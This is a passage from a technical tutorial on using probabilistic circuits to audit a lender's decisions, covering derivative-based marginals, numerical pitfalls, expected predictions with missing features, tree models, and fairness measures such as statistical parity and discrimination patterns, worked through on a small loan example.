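When F is multiplied out, every term contains exactly one indicator of S, so F = s₁·G + s₀·H, where G and H contain no indicator of S. The derivative of F with respect to s₁ is therefore G. Setting s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0 in F also gives G, so G is the joint probability of S=1 and the evidence on the other variables. The same argument applies to any indicator, so every derivative with respect to an indicator is a joint probability.

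The backward pass computes these derivatives from the root down:

- The root's derivative is 1.
- A child of a sum node receives the sum node's derivative times the child's weight.
- A child of a product node receives the product node's derivative times the values of its other children.
- A node with several parents adds up what it receives.

Take the evidence D=1, for which the forward pass gave 0.62. Component A has derivative 0.4, and its input node for S receives 0.4 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.08. Component B has derivative 0.6, and its input node for S receives 0.6 × 1 × 0.9 = 0.54. The derivative with respect to s₁ is therefore 0.08 × 0.8 + 0.54 × 0.3 = 0.226, which is P(S=1, D=1). The same pass gives the others:

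| Indicator | Derivative | What it equals | Divided by P(D=1) = 0.62 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | 0.226 | P(S=1, D=1) | 36.5% of approved applicants are in group 1 |
| s₀ | 0.394 | P(S=0, D=1) | 63.5% are in group 0 |
| x₁ | 0.402 | P(X=1, D=1) | 64.8% have high incomes |
| x₀ | 0.218 | P(X=0, D=1) | 35.2% have low incomes |
| d₁ | 0.62 | P(D=1) | |
| d₀ | 0.38 | P(D=0) | |

The last row isn't consistent with the evidence, but it is useful because it gives the probability that the evidence would have had if D had been 0. With a complete file of 40 fields as evidence, two passes give the probability of the same file with any single field changed.

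Darwiche counts two messages per edge, one up and one down, so the computation is still linear in the size of the circuit. The number of categories also matters when variables have many. *PAR* (2026), a method for suggesting changes that would reverse an unfavourable decision, bounds the computation for all the derivatives by the size of the circuit times the total number of categories. Darwiche takes second derivatives for every pair of variables, which multiplies the computation by roughly the number of variables.

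Few auditors need to program the backward pass, because the automatic differentiation in neural-network libraries already does it. *SynJax* (2023), a library for distributions over structures such as parse trees, uses automatic differentiation to compute marginals from the logarithm of the total weight of all structures.

### Circuit or sampling

An auditor who can run the system, or draw applicants from real files, can estimate the same probabilities by counting. If an event has probability p, the relative standard error of the estimate after n independent samples is √((1 − p) / (n·p)). For 10% relative error, n has to be

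(1 − p) / (p × 0.1²), which for p = 0.000001 is about 100 million.

If an event has a probability of one in a million, a million samples will contain no example of it 37% of the time. A tractable circuit still computes the event's probability in one pass. Importance sampling draws rare cases more often than they occur and then corrects for it. This can greatly reduce the number of samples needed, but the auditor has to know roughly where the rare cases are.

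For common events, plain sampling is often precise enough. With 5,000 applicants sampled from the loan population, the standard error is about 1.0 point for the approval rate in group 1, 0.8 points for group 0, and 1.3 points for the 33.6-point gap between them.

Sampling also needs no circuit. The samples come from the system itself, so they have no fitting error. By the bound in the previous section, a fitted circuit at a total variation distance of 0.01 from the target could be wrong by up to 2 percentage points on either group's rate. An auditor who only wants to know this gap should sample.

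The advantage of a circuit over sampling grows when an audit involves more questions or rarer events. One set of samples can answer thousands of questions, but some answers will be far off by chance, and those about small subgroups will depend on only a few samples. If the circuit is itself the audited system, there is also no error from approximating another system, and exact computation is better in every respect except the effort of setting it up.

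### What goes wrong, and how to test for it

**Underflow.** Multiplying many probabilities can produce a number too small for the computer to store. A record of 150 yes-or-no variables, each with probability one half, has probability 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The 32-bit arithmetic common on graphics processors rounds this to 0. The remedy is to store logarithms, so that products become sums. At a sum node, the program takes out the largest term before adding:

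log(eᵃ + eᵇ) = m + log(eᵃ⁻ᵐ + eᵇ⁻ᵐ), where m is the larger of a and b.

With a = −1000 and b = −1001, both exponentials would become 0 even in 64-bit arithmetic, while the formula gives −999.69. To test for underflow, the auditor evaluates training records and looks for a probability of exactly 0. Repeating the pass in logarithms distinguishes underflow from a true zero, because an impossible record gives minus infinity, while the record of 150 variables gives about −104.

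Ordinary rounding is a much smaller problem, because a forward pass only adds and multiplies non-negative numbers. Darwiche gives a bound on the total rounding error that the backward pass can compute. For P(D=1) in the loan circuit, this bound is about three times the largest relative error at any one node, so it is less than 10⁻¹⁴ in 64-bit arithmetic.

Subtraction is riskier. If an auditor computes a probability of 10⁻¹⁷ by subtracting the complement's probability from 1, the result is 0 in 64-bit arithmetic. In 32-bit arithmetic, this happens at about 10⁻⁸. When possible, the auditor should query the rare event directly.

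If the evidence e is impossible, P(e) = 0 and the conditional probability is 0/0, which most software returns as "not a number". Some careless implementations replace it with 0 or a default value, which can be mistaken for a valid result. The auditor should check P(e) before dividing.

Very rare evidence is harder to notice because the circuit still returns a normal-looking answer, which even a small misfit can make wrong. The loan circuit with continuous income gives an applicant with an income of 200 a 90% chance of approval. Raising the standard deviation in component A from 10 to 12 lowers that chance to 20%, but it reduces the approval rate for incomes between 40 and 60 only from 80.7% to 78.7%. Both circuits compute their answers exactly, but neither contains any real information about incomes of 200. To detect such evidence, the auditor can report P(e) next to every conditional or,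 for continuous evidence, compare its log-density with those of held-out records.

The backward pass also gives wrong marginals on a circuit that is not smooth, as *Smoothing Structured Decomposable Circuits* (2019) explains. For the function 0.5[X=1][Y=1] + 0.25[Y=0] from the first section, the derivative with respect to [X=0] is 0, although the true P(X=0) is 0.25. The 2019 paper gives an algorithm that computes all the derivatives correctly without smoothing the circuit. It runs in time linear in the circuit's size, but the circuit must be deterministic and structured-decomposable.

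Comparing scopes node by node remains the definitive test for smoothness. If the circuit is decomposable, the backward pass provides another test. With every indicator set to 1, the derivatives with respect to any one variable's indicators should add up to the root's value. In the example, the derivatives for X add up to 0.5 but the root's value is 0.75, so X is missing from part of the circuit.

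Some learners produce unnormalised weights, which don't add up to 1. To check for this, the auditor runs a forward pass with all indicators set to 1, which should return 1. If it returns another value Z, the auditor divides every marginal by Z. Conditionals need no correction because Z cancels.

Peharz warns against rescaling each sum node on its own, which can change the distribution. Suppose the root is 0.5·G + 0.5·H, with G = 3[X=1] + 1[X=0] and H = 0.2[X=1] + 0.8[X=0]. The normalising constant Z is 2.5, so P(X=1) = 1.6 / 2.5 = 0.64. Dividing G's weights by 4 and leaving the root's weights unchanged gives P(X=1) = 0.475. The correct method works from the bottom up and, after dividing G's weights by 4, multiplies the root's weight on G by 4. The root's weights become 2 and 0.5, which normalise to 0.8 and 0.2, and P(X=1) stays at 0.64.

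### Software

Several free packages do this work:

| Package | Language | What it computes |
|---|---|---|
| PyJuice | Python (PyTorch) | marginals, conditionals of single variables by the backward pass, gradients for training |
| cirkit | Python (PyTorch) | marginals, and products of compatible circuits |
| SPFlow | Python | marginals, conditionals, samples and approximate most probable states; also learns structures from tables |
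| Juice.jl | Julia | marginals and most probable states |

For a large audit, the packages differ mainly in speed. *Scaling Tractable Probabilistic Circuits* (Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck, 2024) introduces PyJuice, which stores all probabilities as logarithms and groups connections into blocks that a graphics processor can handle together. Its developers timed one round of training on 60,000 records, with a forward and a backward pass for each record. On a circuit with 2.56 million edges, PyJuice took 0.8 seconds, Juice.jl 4.7 seconds and SPFlow more than six hours. On a circuit with 159 million edges, PyJuice took 8.8 seconds, or about 0.15 milliseconds per record. The developers ran these tests on a single consumer graphics card, and the other packages may have become faster since. Any of the packages is fast enough for a circuit the size of the loan model.

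The loan circuit is a good first test for whichever package the auditor uses. The package should return 0.62 for P(D=1), 0.452 and 0.788 for the two groups' approval rates, and 1 when no variables are observed.

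## Expected predictions and moments when features are missing

The queries so far have all been about the circuit's own variables. Now suppose a lender uses a separate predictor, which offers each applicant a loan of

f = 10 + 20X − 4S

in thousands of dollars, so a high income adds 20 and membership of group 1 takes away 4. With the loan circuit as the population circuit, an auditor can compute the average offer, how much offers vary, and what someone with a half-empty file can expect.

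### The average offer, with and without income

The k-th moment of a predictor f under a population circuit p is the average of its k-th power:

M_k(f, p) = Σ_x p(x) · f(x)^k.

M₁ is the mean and M₂ − M₁² is the variance. Summing D out of the loan circuit leaves four kinds of applicant:

| Group S | Income X | Probability | Offer f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.182 | 10 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.318 | 30 |
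| 1 | 0 | 0.278 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.222 | 26 |

The mean offer is 18.8 and the mean square is 464.48. The variance is therefore 464.48 − 18.8² = 111.04, and the standard deviation is 10.54.

If some features are missing, the auditor splits x into an observed part o and a missing part m. The expected prediction averages f over every way of completing the file, weighting each by its probability given the evidence:

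E[f | o] = Σ_m p(m | o) · f(o, m).

The expected prediction is M₁ under the conditioned circuit from the previous section. An applicant from group 1 has a high income with probability 0.444, so the expected offer is 10 + 20 × 0.444 − 4 = 14.88. For group 0 the probability is 0.636 and the expected offer is 22.72. The coefficient on S accounts for 4 of the 7.84 gap, and the other 3.84 (20 × 0.192) comes through X, because high incomes are less common in group 1.

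Most software deals with a blank field by imputation, which means filling in one plausible value. The choice of value makes a large difference here:

| Treatment of the missing income | S=1 | S=0 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected prediction | 14.88 | 22.72 | 7.84 |
| Fill in the overall mean, 0.54 | 16.8 | 20.8 | 4 |
| Fill in the overall median, 1 | 26 | 30 | 4 |
| Fill in the group's most probable value | 6 | 30 | 24 |

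*What to Expect of Classifiers?* (Khosravi, Liang and colleagues, 2019) shows that replacing missing features with their means gives the expected prediction if the predictor is linear and the features are independent. The lender's f is linear, but income depends on group, so filling in the overall mean income hides half of the gap. Filling in each group's mean income would give the right answer, but only because f is linear.

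An auditor should still find out how the deployed system handles missing values. If the lender fills in the overall mean income, it offers 16.8 to an applicant from group 1 with no recorded income. Such applicants would get 14.88 on average if the lender knew their incomes.

### Means and covariances of the circuit's own variables

For a linear predictor, the auditor needs only the means and covariances of the features. Peharz shows how to compute them all by passing vectors and matrices up the circuit instead of single numbers. A product node concatenates its children's mean vectors, and a sum node takes the weighted average of its children's mean vectors. In the loan circuit, the means of (S, X, D) are (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) in component A and (0.3, 0.7, 0.9) in component B. The root weights these by 0.4 and 0.6 and returns (0.5, 0.54, 0.62).

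For covariances, a product node fills in zeros between variables from different children, since they are independent there. A sum node averages its children's covariance matrices and adds the covariance of their means. With two children of weights 0.4 and 0.6, the added term for a pair of variables is 0.24 times the difference in one variable's means times the difference in the other's. For S and X it is 0.24 × 0.5 × (−0.4) = −0.048. For X alone, the average variance within the components is 0.21 and the added term is 0.0384, which makes 0.2484. The variance of f follows without any list of applicants:

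20² × 0.2484 + 4² × 0.25 + 2 × 20 × (−4) × (−0.048) = 111.04.

This works for any linear predictor and any smooth and decomposable population circuit. With n variables, the pass carries a matrix of n² numbers, so it is much slower than a marginal query but still runs in polynomial time.

A mean can also be a value that no individual gets. Every applicant from group 1 gets an offer of either 6 or 26, though the mean is 14.88. Means are sensitive to rare extremes as well. In an example from Peharz, a quantity lies near −10 with probability 99.9% and near 9 otherwise, and its mean is −9.98. Moving the rare value from 9 to 9,000 shifts the mean to −0.99, while the median stays at about −10. Peharz therefore recommends keeping the whole distribution until the last step of a calculation, since replacing it earlier with a single value can make the final answer arbitrarily bad.

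### A recursion on pairs of nodes

When features interact, means and covariances are not enough. Suppose the lender adds 20 for a high income in group 0 but only 10 in group 1. The offers are then 10 and 30 in group 0, and 6 and 16 in group 1. Khosravi, Choi and colleagues (2019), in *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions*, give an exact algorithm for such predictors if they have the form of a regression circuit. A regression circuit looks like a probabilistic circuit, but it adds up the parameters on the connections that an input activates:

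```
root: sum
   connection worth 6:    [S=1]  ×  sum over X (10 if X=1, 0 if X=0)
   connection worth 10:   [S=0]  ×  sum over X (20 if X=1, 0 if X=0)
```

An applicant with S=1 and X=1 activates the connections worth 6 and 10, and gets 16.

The algorithm for the mean, EC2, starts from the two roots and works down through pairs of nodes, one from each circuit:

- For two sum nodes, it takes every pair of children. To the expected output of the regression child, it adds the parameter on that child's connection times the probability that the input activates the child. It multiplies the result by the population child's weight and adds up all the pairs.
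- For two product nodes, the output is a left part plus a right part. The expected output is the probability that the left condition holds times the expected right part, plus the same with left and right exchanged.
- For two input nodes, the algorithm only checks whether their indicators agree.

On the loan circuit there are four pairs below the root:

| Component and branch | Probability of the branch | From the income parameter | From the branch's own parameter | Sum |
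|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, S=1 | 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.3 × 10 = 2.4 | 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 | 7.2 |
| A, S=0 | 0.2 | 0.2 × 0.3 × 20 = 1.2 | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 3.2 |
| B, S=1 | 0.3 | 0.3 × 0.7 × 10 = 2.1 | 0.3 × 6 = 1.8 | 3.9 |
| B, S=0 | 0.7 | 0.7 × 0.7 × 20 = 9.8 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 | 16.8 |

The mean offer is 0.4 × 10.4 + 0.6 × 20.7 = 16.58. When features are missing, the auditor enters the known features as evidence in the population circuit and divides the result by the probability of that evidence. If only S=1 is known, the two rows for S=0 contribute zero, and the expected offer is (0.4 × 7.2 + 0.6 × 3.9) / 0.5 = 10.44.

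MC2 extends this to higher moments with the binomial formula. At a product node, the square of left plus right is left² + 2 × left × right + right², and because the two parts are independent, the mean of left × right is the product of their means. For the original f in component A, the group part, −4S, has mean −3.2 and mean square 12.8, and the income part, 20X, has mean 6 and mean square 120. The mean square of their sum is 12.8 + 2 × (−3.2) × 6 + 120 = 94.4. Adding the constant 10 raises the mean square to 94.4 + 2 × 10 × 2.8 + 100 = 250.4. The same steps give 607.2 for component B. The weighted mean over the two components is 0.4 × 250.4 + 0.6 × 607.2 = 464.48, the mean square found earlier.

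If the circuits have s_n and s_m connections, computing the k-th moment takes O(k² s_n s_m) steps. The k² arises because the algorithm keeps all moments up to the k-th for each pair of connections, and each moment is a sum of up to k + 1 terms. The algorithm also has to store results to avoid computing the same pair twice. The bound is loose because the algorithm only pairs connections in the same vtree node. Two circuits with 10,000 connections each give 100 million pairs, but if the connections are spread evenly over 40 vtree nodes, the algorithm processes only 2.5 million of them.

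Because the two circuits share a vtree, the two nodes in each pair depend on the same variables, so the sums split as they do for any two compatible circuits.

Only the regression circuit has to be deterministic. Squaring a sum over children produces a cross term for every two children, and these terms are all zero when at most one child is active. Khosravi and colleagues also use determinism to simplify products of conditions when they compute the mean. The table in the first section did not require determinism for expected predictions because a predictor can also be an ordinary circuit, which multiplies by its weights. An auditor can square such a predictor by multiplying it with itself, but the squared circuit may have as many connections as the square of the original number, and each higher power multiplies the size again.

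### Where exact computation stops

Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing any moment is #P-hard when the two circuits have different vtrees. Their proof turns counting the solutions of a logical formula into computing an expected prediction. For example, giving every occurrence of a variable its own copy turns (X or Y) and (not X or Y) into (X₁ or Y₁) and (not X₂ or Y₂). The population circuit spreads its probability evenly over the four assignments in which the copies agree, and it is small if it groups X₁ with X₂ and Y₁ with Y₂. The predictor returns 1 when the copied formula is true, and its circuit is small if it groups X₁ with Y₁ and X₂ with Y₂. The average prediction is 2/4, because two of the four assignments to X and Y solve the original formula. A fast algorithm for circuits with different vtrees could therefore be used to count the solutions of any formula quickly.

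Some population circuits avoid the problem. Peharz calls a circuit omni-compatible if an auditor can combine it with any smooth and decomposable circuit over the same variables, and gives mixtures of fully factorised distributions as an example. The loan circuit is such a mixture, but a mixture may need a great many components to fit real data.

A shared vtree is not enough to make a classifier's expected output tractable. A classifier usually turns its score z into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The sigmoid of a sum doesn't split into separate terms for separate variables, and Khosravi and colleagues prove that computing the expected output is then NP-hard.

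The proof builds on their earlier paper, *What to Expect of Classifiers?*, which pairs a logistic regression classifier, the sigmoid of a linear score, with a naive Bayes model of the population. In naive Bayes, the features are independent once the class is known, as in the loan circuit with A and B as classes. Multiplying the score by a large number makes the sigmoid almost a step from 0 to 1. The average output then nearly equals the probability that the score exceeds a threshold, which earlier work had shown to be NP-hard to compute.

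### Approximating a probability from moments

Since the moments of the score remain easy to compute, Khosravi and colleagues use them in a Taylor series. Around the mean score μ, the second-order approximation is

E[σ(z)] ≈ σ(μ) + ½ σ″(μ) · Var(z).

The first-order term is zero, so the first-order approximation is just σ(μ), the sigmoid of the average score.

Suppose the missing features make an applicant's score 0 or 4 at even odds. The true expected probability is (0.5 + 0.982) / 2 = 0.741. The first-order approximation gives 0.881 and the second-order one 0.721. Higher orders can improve this, but they can also ruin it:

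| Score, at even odds | True value | First order | Second order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 4 | 0.741 | 0.881 | 0.721 | 0.735 |
| −2 or 10 | 0.560 | 0.982 | 0.676 | −0.049 |

In the last row, the fourth-order result is a negative probability. The Taylor series of the sigmoid around μ converges only for scores within √(μ² + π²) of μ. That distance is 3.7 in the first row, where the scores lie 2 from their mean, and 5.1 in the second, where they lie 6 away and the series diverges. An auditor should distrust the approximation when the score has a standard deviation of several units.

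Sampling is often the better choice here. The auditor conditions the population circuit on the evidence, draws 10,000 completions and runs the classifier on each. Because the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the standard error of their mean is at most 0.005. The Taylor approximation has no comparable guarantee.

### Building the classifier into the circuit

If one joint distribution contains both the features and the class, the expected prediction can be computed exactly without going through the sigmoid. Averaging P(class | all features) over the missing features gives P(class | observed features), which is an ordinary conditional query. In the loan circuit, the approval probability for group 1 is 33.6% with a low income and 59.7% with a high one. The average over income is 0.556 × 33.6% + 0.444 × 59.7% = 45.2%, the same value we computed directly in the previous section.

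*What to Expect of Classifiers?* describes naive conformant learning, which takes an existing logistic regression and finds a naive Bayes model that gives exactly the same class probabilities on every complete input. Infinitely many naive Bayes models meet this condition, so the method picks the one under which the recorded features are most likely.

The expected prediction depends on the population assumed. One of the paper's examples pairs a logistic regression on two features with two naive Bayes models that both match it, apart from rounding. If only the second feature is known, and equals 1, the expected prediction is about 47% under one naive Bayes model and about 35% under the other. Anyone who reports an expected prediction therefore has to say which population it assumes.

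Khosravi and colleagues also use expected predictions to explain decisions. They look for the smallest set of features favouring a decision that would still produce it on average when the other favourable features are treated as missing and all the unfavourable ones are kept. Suppose the lender marks offers of 20 or more as "large", and an applicant from group 0 with a high income gets 30. The average offer is 18.8 when no features are known, which is below 20, but 22.72 when only the group is known. Membership of group 0 alone is therefore enough to explain a large offer, although the lender's formula gives far more weight to income.

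### Experiments with missing features

Khosravi and colleagues tested EC2 on four regression datasets and the Taylor approximation on two sets of images:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Training records | Yes-or-no features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | age of a shellfish | 2,923 | 71 |
| Delta | aileron control of an F16 aircraft | 4,990 | 55 |
| Elevators | elevator control of an F16 aircraft | 11,619 | 182 |
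| Insurance | yearly medical costs | 936 | 36 |
| MNIST | handwritten digit | 48,000 | 784 |
| Fashion | type of clothing | 48,000 | 784 |

As growing shares of the features were removed from the test records, the experiments compared expected predictions with four kinds of imputation: the mean, the median, the most probable completion under the population circuit, and MICE, which predicts each missing feature from the others in repeated rounds. On the regression datasets, the expected predictions had the lowest errors overall. The most probable completion also did very well on the image datasets, which suggests that a good population circuit accounts for part of the gain.

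On the images, the first-order approximation was more accurate than every kind of imputation. But accuracy depends only on which class has the highest probability, so these results don't show that the approximated probabilities are right. For example, a probability of 0.881 in place of 0.741 leads to the same decision.

EC2 also predicted faster on one configuration of Elevators, taking 31 seconds compared with 364 for MICE and 994 for sampling, though learning the population circuit took an additional, one-time 2,105 seconds. On Insurance, the smallest dataset, EC2 took 13 seconds and MICE took 11.

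The setup is a serious restriction for an audit. The researchers chose a random vtree and trained both the predictor and the population circuit to follow it. A lender's existing model will hardly ever be a regression circuit, let alone one with a convenient vtree, so the auditor would have to fit a surrogate regression circuit.

Naive conformant learning starts from a logistic regression that already exists, so it avoids this difficulty. Khosravi and colleagues compared it with filling in each feature's minimum, maximum, mean or median. On three datasets of tabular or genetic records, the weighted F1 scores, which combine precision and recall over the classes, were as follows:

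| Dataset | 40% missing: conformant / best imputation | 80% missing: conformant / best imputation |
|---|---|---|
| CovType (forest cover) | 61.7 / 58.1 | 51.7 / 46.3 |
| Adult (census records) | 81.2 / 79.8 | 73.5 / 76.0 |
| Splice (DNA sequences) | 87.2 / 82.3 | 59.1 / 45.7 |

The method did best in every case except Adult with 80% of the features missing. It did less well at reproducing the probabilities that the logistic regression would give with complete data. On Splice, simple imputation came slightly closer to those probabilities when 60% or 80% of the features were missing.

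### The insurance analysis

Khosravi and colleagues also use their circuits as an analyst hired by an insurance company might. They take the regression circuit trained on the Insurance data, which contains the yearly health costs of people in the United States, and ask what it predicts on average for different groups:

| Group | Mean predicted cost | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers | $31,355 | |
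| Non-smokers | $8,741 | |
| Women | $14,170 | |
| Men | $13,196 | |
| Female smokers with one child, southeast | $30,974 | $11,229 |
| Female smokers with one child, southwest | $27,250 | $7,717 |

The expected prediction differs by $22,614 between smokers and non-smokers, and by $974 between women and men. Khosravi and colleagues read this as reassuring, since the reverse would suggest an unfair or faulty model. But the $974 is a total, like the gap of 7.84 in the loan example. It combines the effect of gender in the predictor with the effects of every other difference between the women and men in the population circuit, so it could be small because two large effects cancel.

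They find the regional comparison more striking for its standard deviations than for its means, and conclude that the model treats this group very differently in the two regions. The standard deviation measures how much predictions vary from person to person, not the margin of error for the mean. Even if the predictor has no regional rule, the standard deviation could differ because the circuit expects a wider range of ages in one region.

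Only 4 records in the data match the description for the southeast, and 3 for the southwest, so the exact figures for these groups probably reflect mostly the circuit's smoothing, meaning its inferences from similar people elsewhere in the data. If the standard deviations are about right, the average of 4 records has a standard error of about $5,600 and the average of 3 about $4,500. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of about $7,200, nearly twice the reported gap of $3,724. The records alone couldn't establish that gap, and computing it exactly doesn't add evidence for it.

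Khosravi and colleagues say they use a circuit because each added condition leaves fewer matching records, often none, and then the query cannot be answered directly from the data. They add that an analyst may have access to the models but not the records, for example when two insurers want to cooperate without sharing personal data.

Both points are fair, and smoothing is a legitimate way to estimate an average from little data, but it can't show that a small group differs from its neighbours in a way the circuit has not learned. Each regional group makes up less than half a percent of the records, so the bound in the section on checking the fit puts no useful limit on the error for that group, even when the total variation distance is only 0.01.

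Because the predictor is available, the auditor can bound a group's average prediction without knowing the population. The average must lie between the lowest and highest predictions that the model can give the group's members, which are 6 and 26 for group 1 in the loan example. A poor population circuit causes little error when this range is narrow, but when it is wide, the auditor should report the number of matching records beside the average and check how much the average changes when the circuit is refitted on resampled data.

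### Decision trees and tree ensembles

Trees need far less structure than regression circuits. Khosravi, Vergari and colleagues (2020), in *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees*, prove that the expected prediction of a tree is a weighted sum of marginals:

E[f | o] = Σ over leaves (value of the leaf × P(path to the leaf, o)) / P(o).

Each leaf takes one forward pass, so the population circuit only has to be smooth and decomposable, and no vtree is necessary. Suppose a tree offers 28 for a high income and, for a low income, 10 in group 0 and 6 in group 1. With only D=1 known, the expected offer is

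(28 × 0.402 + 10 × 0.1246 + 6 × 0.0934) / 0.62 = 21.07.

An input reaches exactly one leaf of a tree, so squaring the leaf values in the same formula gives the second moment. For a forest that sums its trees, the mean is the sum of the trees' means, but the second moment requires a marginal for every pair of leaves from different trees. With 100 trees of 32 leaves each, the mean takes 3,200 leaf queries and the second moment about 5 million.

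The result covers regression trees and classification trees that store probabilities in their leaves. Boosted classifiers usually add up the trees' scores and apply a sigmoid. The hardness result also applies to these classifiers, because a sum of one-split trees can reproduce any logistic regression on yes-or-no features. An auditor can still compute the exact mean of the score before the sigmoid.

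Popular tree software handles missing values more crudely. XGBoost, a boosted-tree library, learns at each split which branch should receive records with a missing value. If the training data had no missing values, it sends such records to the first branch. C4.5, an older algorithm, follows all the branches and weights them by their frequencies in the training data, which ignores much of the information in the other features.

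Khosravi and colleagues compared expected predictions with XGBoost's default handling of missing values and with filling in medians on the Insurance data, deleting between 10% and 90% of the values at random. When values were missing only at deployment, expected predictions had the lowest error for a forest of five trees. XGBoost was at a disadvantage in that test because its training data had no missing values. When values were also missing during training, a single XGBoost tree did as well as expected predictions until 40% of the values were missing.

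In that second setting, recomputing the leaf values gave clearly lower error than the other two methods. Each new value is an average of the training outcomes, with each outcome weighted by the probability that its record, given its missing values, reaches the leaf. The evidence comes from one small dataset, and the researchers call their experiments preliminary.

When XGBoost trains on incomplete data, it can create leaves that only records with a missing value reach. Khosravi and colleagues omit these leaves from their calculation. An auditor of a deployed XGBoost model should include them, because they affect the predictions for people with incomplete records.

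Sometimes an auditor doesn't need a population model. For example, a decision tree might approve anyone with a high income and, among people with low incomes, anyone with a job. An applicant with a job is approved whatever their income, but software that follows the tree from the top can't get past the first question if the income is blank. *Leveraging Predictive Equivalence in Decision Trees* (2025) rewrites trees as logical formulas that don't depend on the order of the questions. It proves that whenever the formula returns a prediction despite missing features, the tree would make the same prediction with the true values. The auditor can then compute expected predictions only for the applicants whose outcome the formula leaves undecided.

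### Other predictors

Later work has extended exact averages to some other kinds of model, including support vector machines. A support vector machine scores a new record with a weighted sum of its similarities to stored examples, measured by a function called a kernel. When features are missing, the expected score is the same weighted sum of the expected similarities. *Tractable Computation of Expected Kernels* (2021) introduces kernel circuits and gives structural conditions under which these expectations can be computed exactly in polynomial time.

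Peharz and co-authors study decomposable neural networks, which keep the circuit's disjoint-scope rule but allow negative weights and arbitrary functions at the inputs. An auditor can compute the exact average output of these networks when the inputs follow independent normal distributions. Ordinary neural networks lack this structure, so the auditor has to sample or fit a surrogate.

### Blanks that carry information

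The expected prediction assumes that a blank gives no information about the missing value beyond what the observed features already provide. Khosravi and colleagues cite a proof that, for a predictor that is optimal on complete data, expected predictions are consistent, meaning they converge to the right answer as data accumulate, if the chance of a blank depends only on the observed values. Most of the experiments above deleted values at random, so they satisfy this condition by design.

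Real applicants may leave the income field blank because their income is low. Suppose that in group 1, people with low incomes do so twice as often as people with high incomes. Among group 1 applicants who leave the field blank, the probability of a high income is then 0.222 / (0.222 + 2 × 0.278) = 28.5%, and their average offer with full information would be 11.7 instead of 14.88. If people with high incomes leave the field blank twice as often as people with low incomes, the average would be 18.3.

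The auditor can't tell from the loan files which of these holds, because the files never contain the income of someone who left it out. Adding a variable to the circuit that records whether the field is blank doesn't solve this. The auditor can check a sample of the files with no income listed against another source, such as tax records, or repeat the calculation under several assumptions and report the range from 11.7 to 18.3.

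## Checking fairness

In the loan circuit, the decision D is one of the variables, so an auditor can compare the lender's treatment of the two groups with ordinary marginal and conditional queries. With a separate predictor, the auditor compares expected predictions instead of approval rates. Choosing what to compare is harder, because some definitions of fairness are incompatible with each other, as Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues (2025) point out in *ProbLog4Fairness*.

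### Group measures

Statistical parity holds when both groups have the same approval rate. The loan circuit gives 45.2% for group 1 and 78.8% for group 0, a parity gap of 0.336. The impact ratio is 0.452 / 0.788 = 0.57.

Equalised odds compares the groups separately among people who deserved a loan and people who did not. It needs the true outcome as a variable, because D only records what the lender decided. Let Y be 1 if the applicant would repay, and suppose that 50% of type A and 90% of type B would. Adding an input node for Y to each component changes none of the earlier answers, and every measure becomes a pair of conditional queries:

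| Measure | Compares across groups | Group 0 | Group 1 | Gap | Needs Y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | P(D=1 given S) | 0.788 | 0.452 | 0.336 | no |
| Parity at low income | P(D=1 given S, X=0) | 0.685 | 0.336 | 0.349 | no |
| Parity at high income | P(D=1 given S, X=1) | 0.847 | 0.597 | 0.250 | no |
| Equalised odds, would repay | P(D=1 given S, Y=1) | 0.833 | 0.552 | 0.281 | yes |
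| Equalised odds, would not repay | P(D=1 given S, Y=0) | 0.559 | 0.271 | 0.288 | yes |

The rows for low and high income show that the gap persists among people in the same income band, so a lender could not explain all of it by saying that more of group 0 is in the high band.

Parity and equalised odds can also conflict. A lender that approved exactly the applicants who would repay would satisfy equalised odds, because it would make no errors in either group. But 83.6% of group 0 would repay, compared with 64.4% of group 1, so the parity gap would be 19 points and the impact ratio 0.77.

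The auditor rarely has Y for everyone. The lender's files show repayment only for the 62% of applicants who got a loan. A learner can sum out the missing values, but this assumes that refused applicants would have repaid as often as approved applicants with the same recorded features.

The auditor also has to check whether D is a score or a decision. If the lender approves everyone the circuit scores at 50% or higher, it refuses low-income applicants from group 1 and approves everybody else. The approval rates are then 44.4% and 100%, a gap of 56 percentage points instead of 34. With more variables, this gap is no longer easy to compute, because finding how often a score exceeds a cutoff is NP-hard even for naive Bayes.

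### The four-fifths benchmark

The usual benchmark for the impact ratio comes from US employment law. Federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Equal Employment Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). The loan circuit's ratio of 0.57 is far below 0.8, but the rule covers hiring and promotion, so for a lender it is only a point of comparison. Even for employers it is not a strict limit. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it is based on small numbers.

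The EEOC may also withdraw the four-fifths test soon. On October 16, 2026, it sent a final rule for review that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its guidelines, which probably include the test, according to the National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). Existing obligations generally remain until the final rule takes effect. After that, people could still claim that a neutral-looking procedure harms one group more than another, because those claims rest on the Civil Rights Act.

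If the auditor fitted the circuit to the lender's files and the total variation distance is 0.01, each approval rate has a 2-point margin, so the true ratio is between about 0.53 and 0.62, still clearly below 0.8.

### Discrimination patterns

Group measures compare whole groups, and many applicants leave part of the form blank. A model that can sum out missing features is in effect a separate classifier for every possible set of completed fields, and any of these classifiers could be unfair. Choi, Farnadi and colleagues (2019) introduced a test for this in *Learning Fair Naive Bayes Classifiers by Discovering and Eliminating Discrimination Patterns*. It measures how much the probability of a favourable decision d changes when a person discloses sensitive attributes x, given that the lender already knows y:

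Δ(x, y) = P(d | x, y) − P(d | y).

The known part y can be empty, and it can include other sensitive attributes. If the change is larger than a threshold δ in either direction, x and y form a discrimination pattern. A model with no patterns is δ-fair. The loan circuit has six combinations to check:

| Already known | Disclosed | Approval before | Approval after | Change | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
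| nothing | S=0 | 0.620 | 0.788 | +0.168 | 50.0% |
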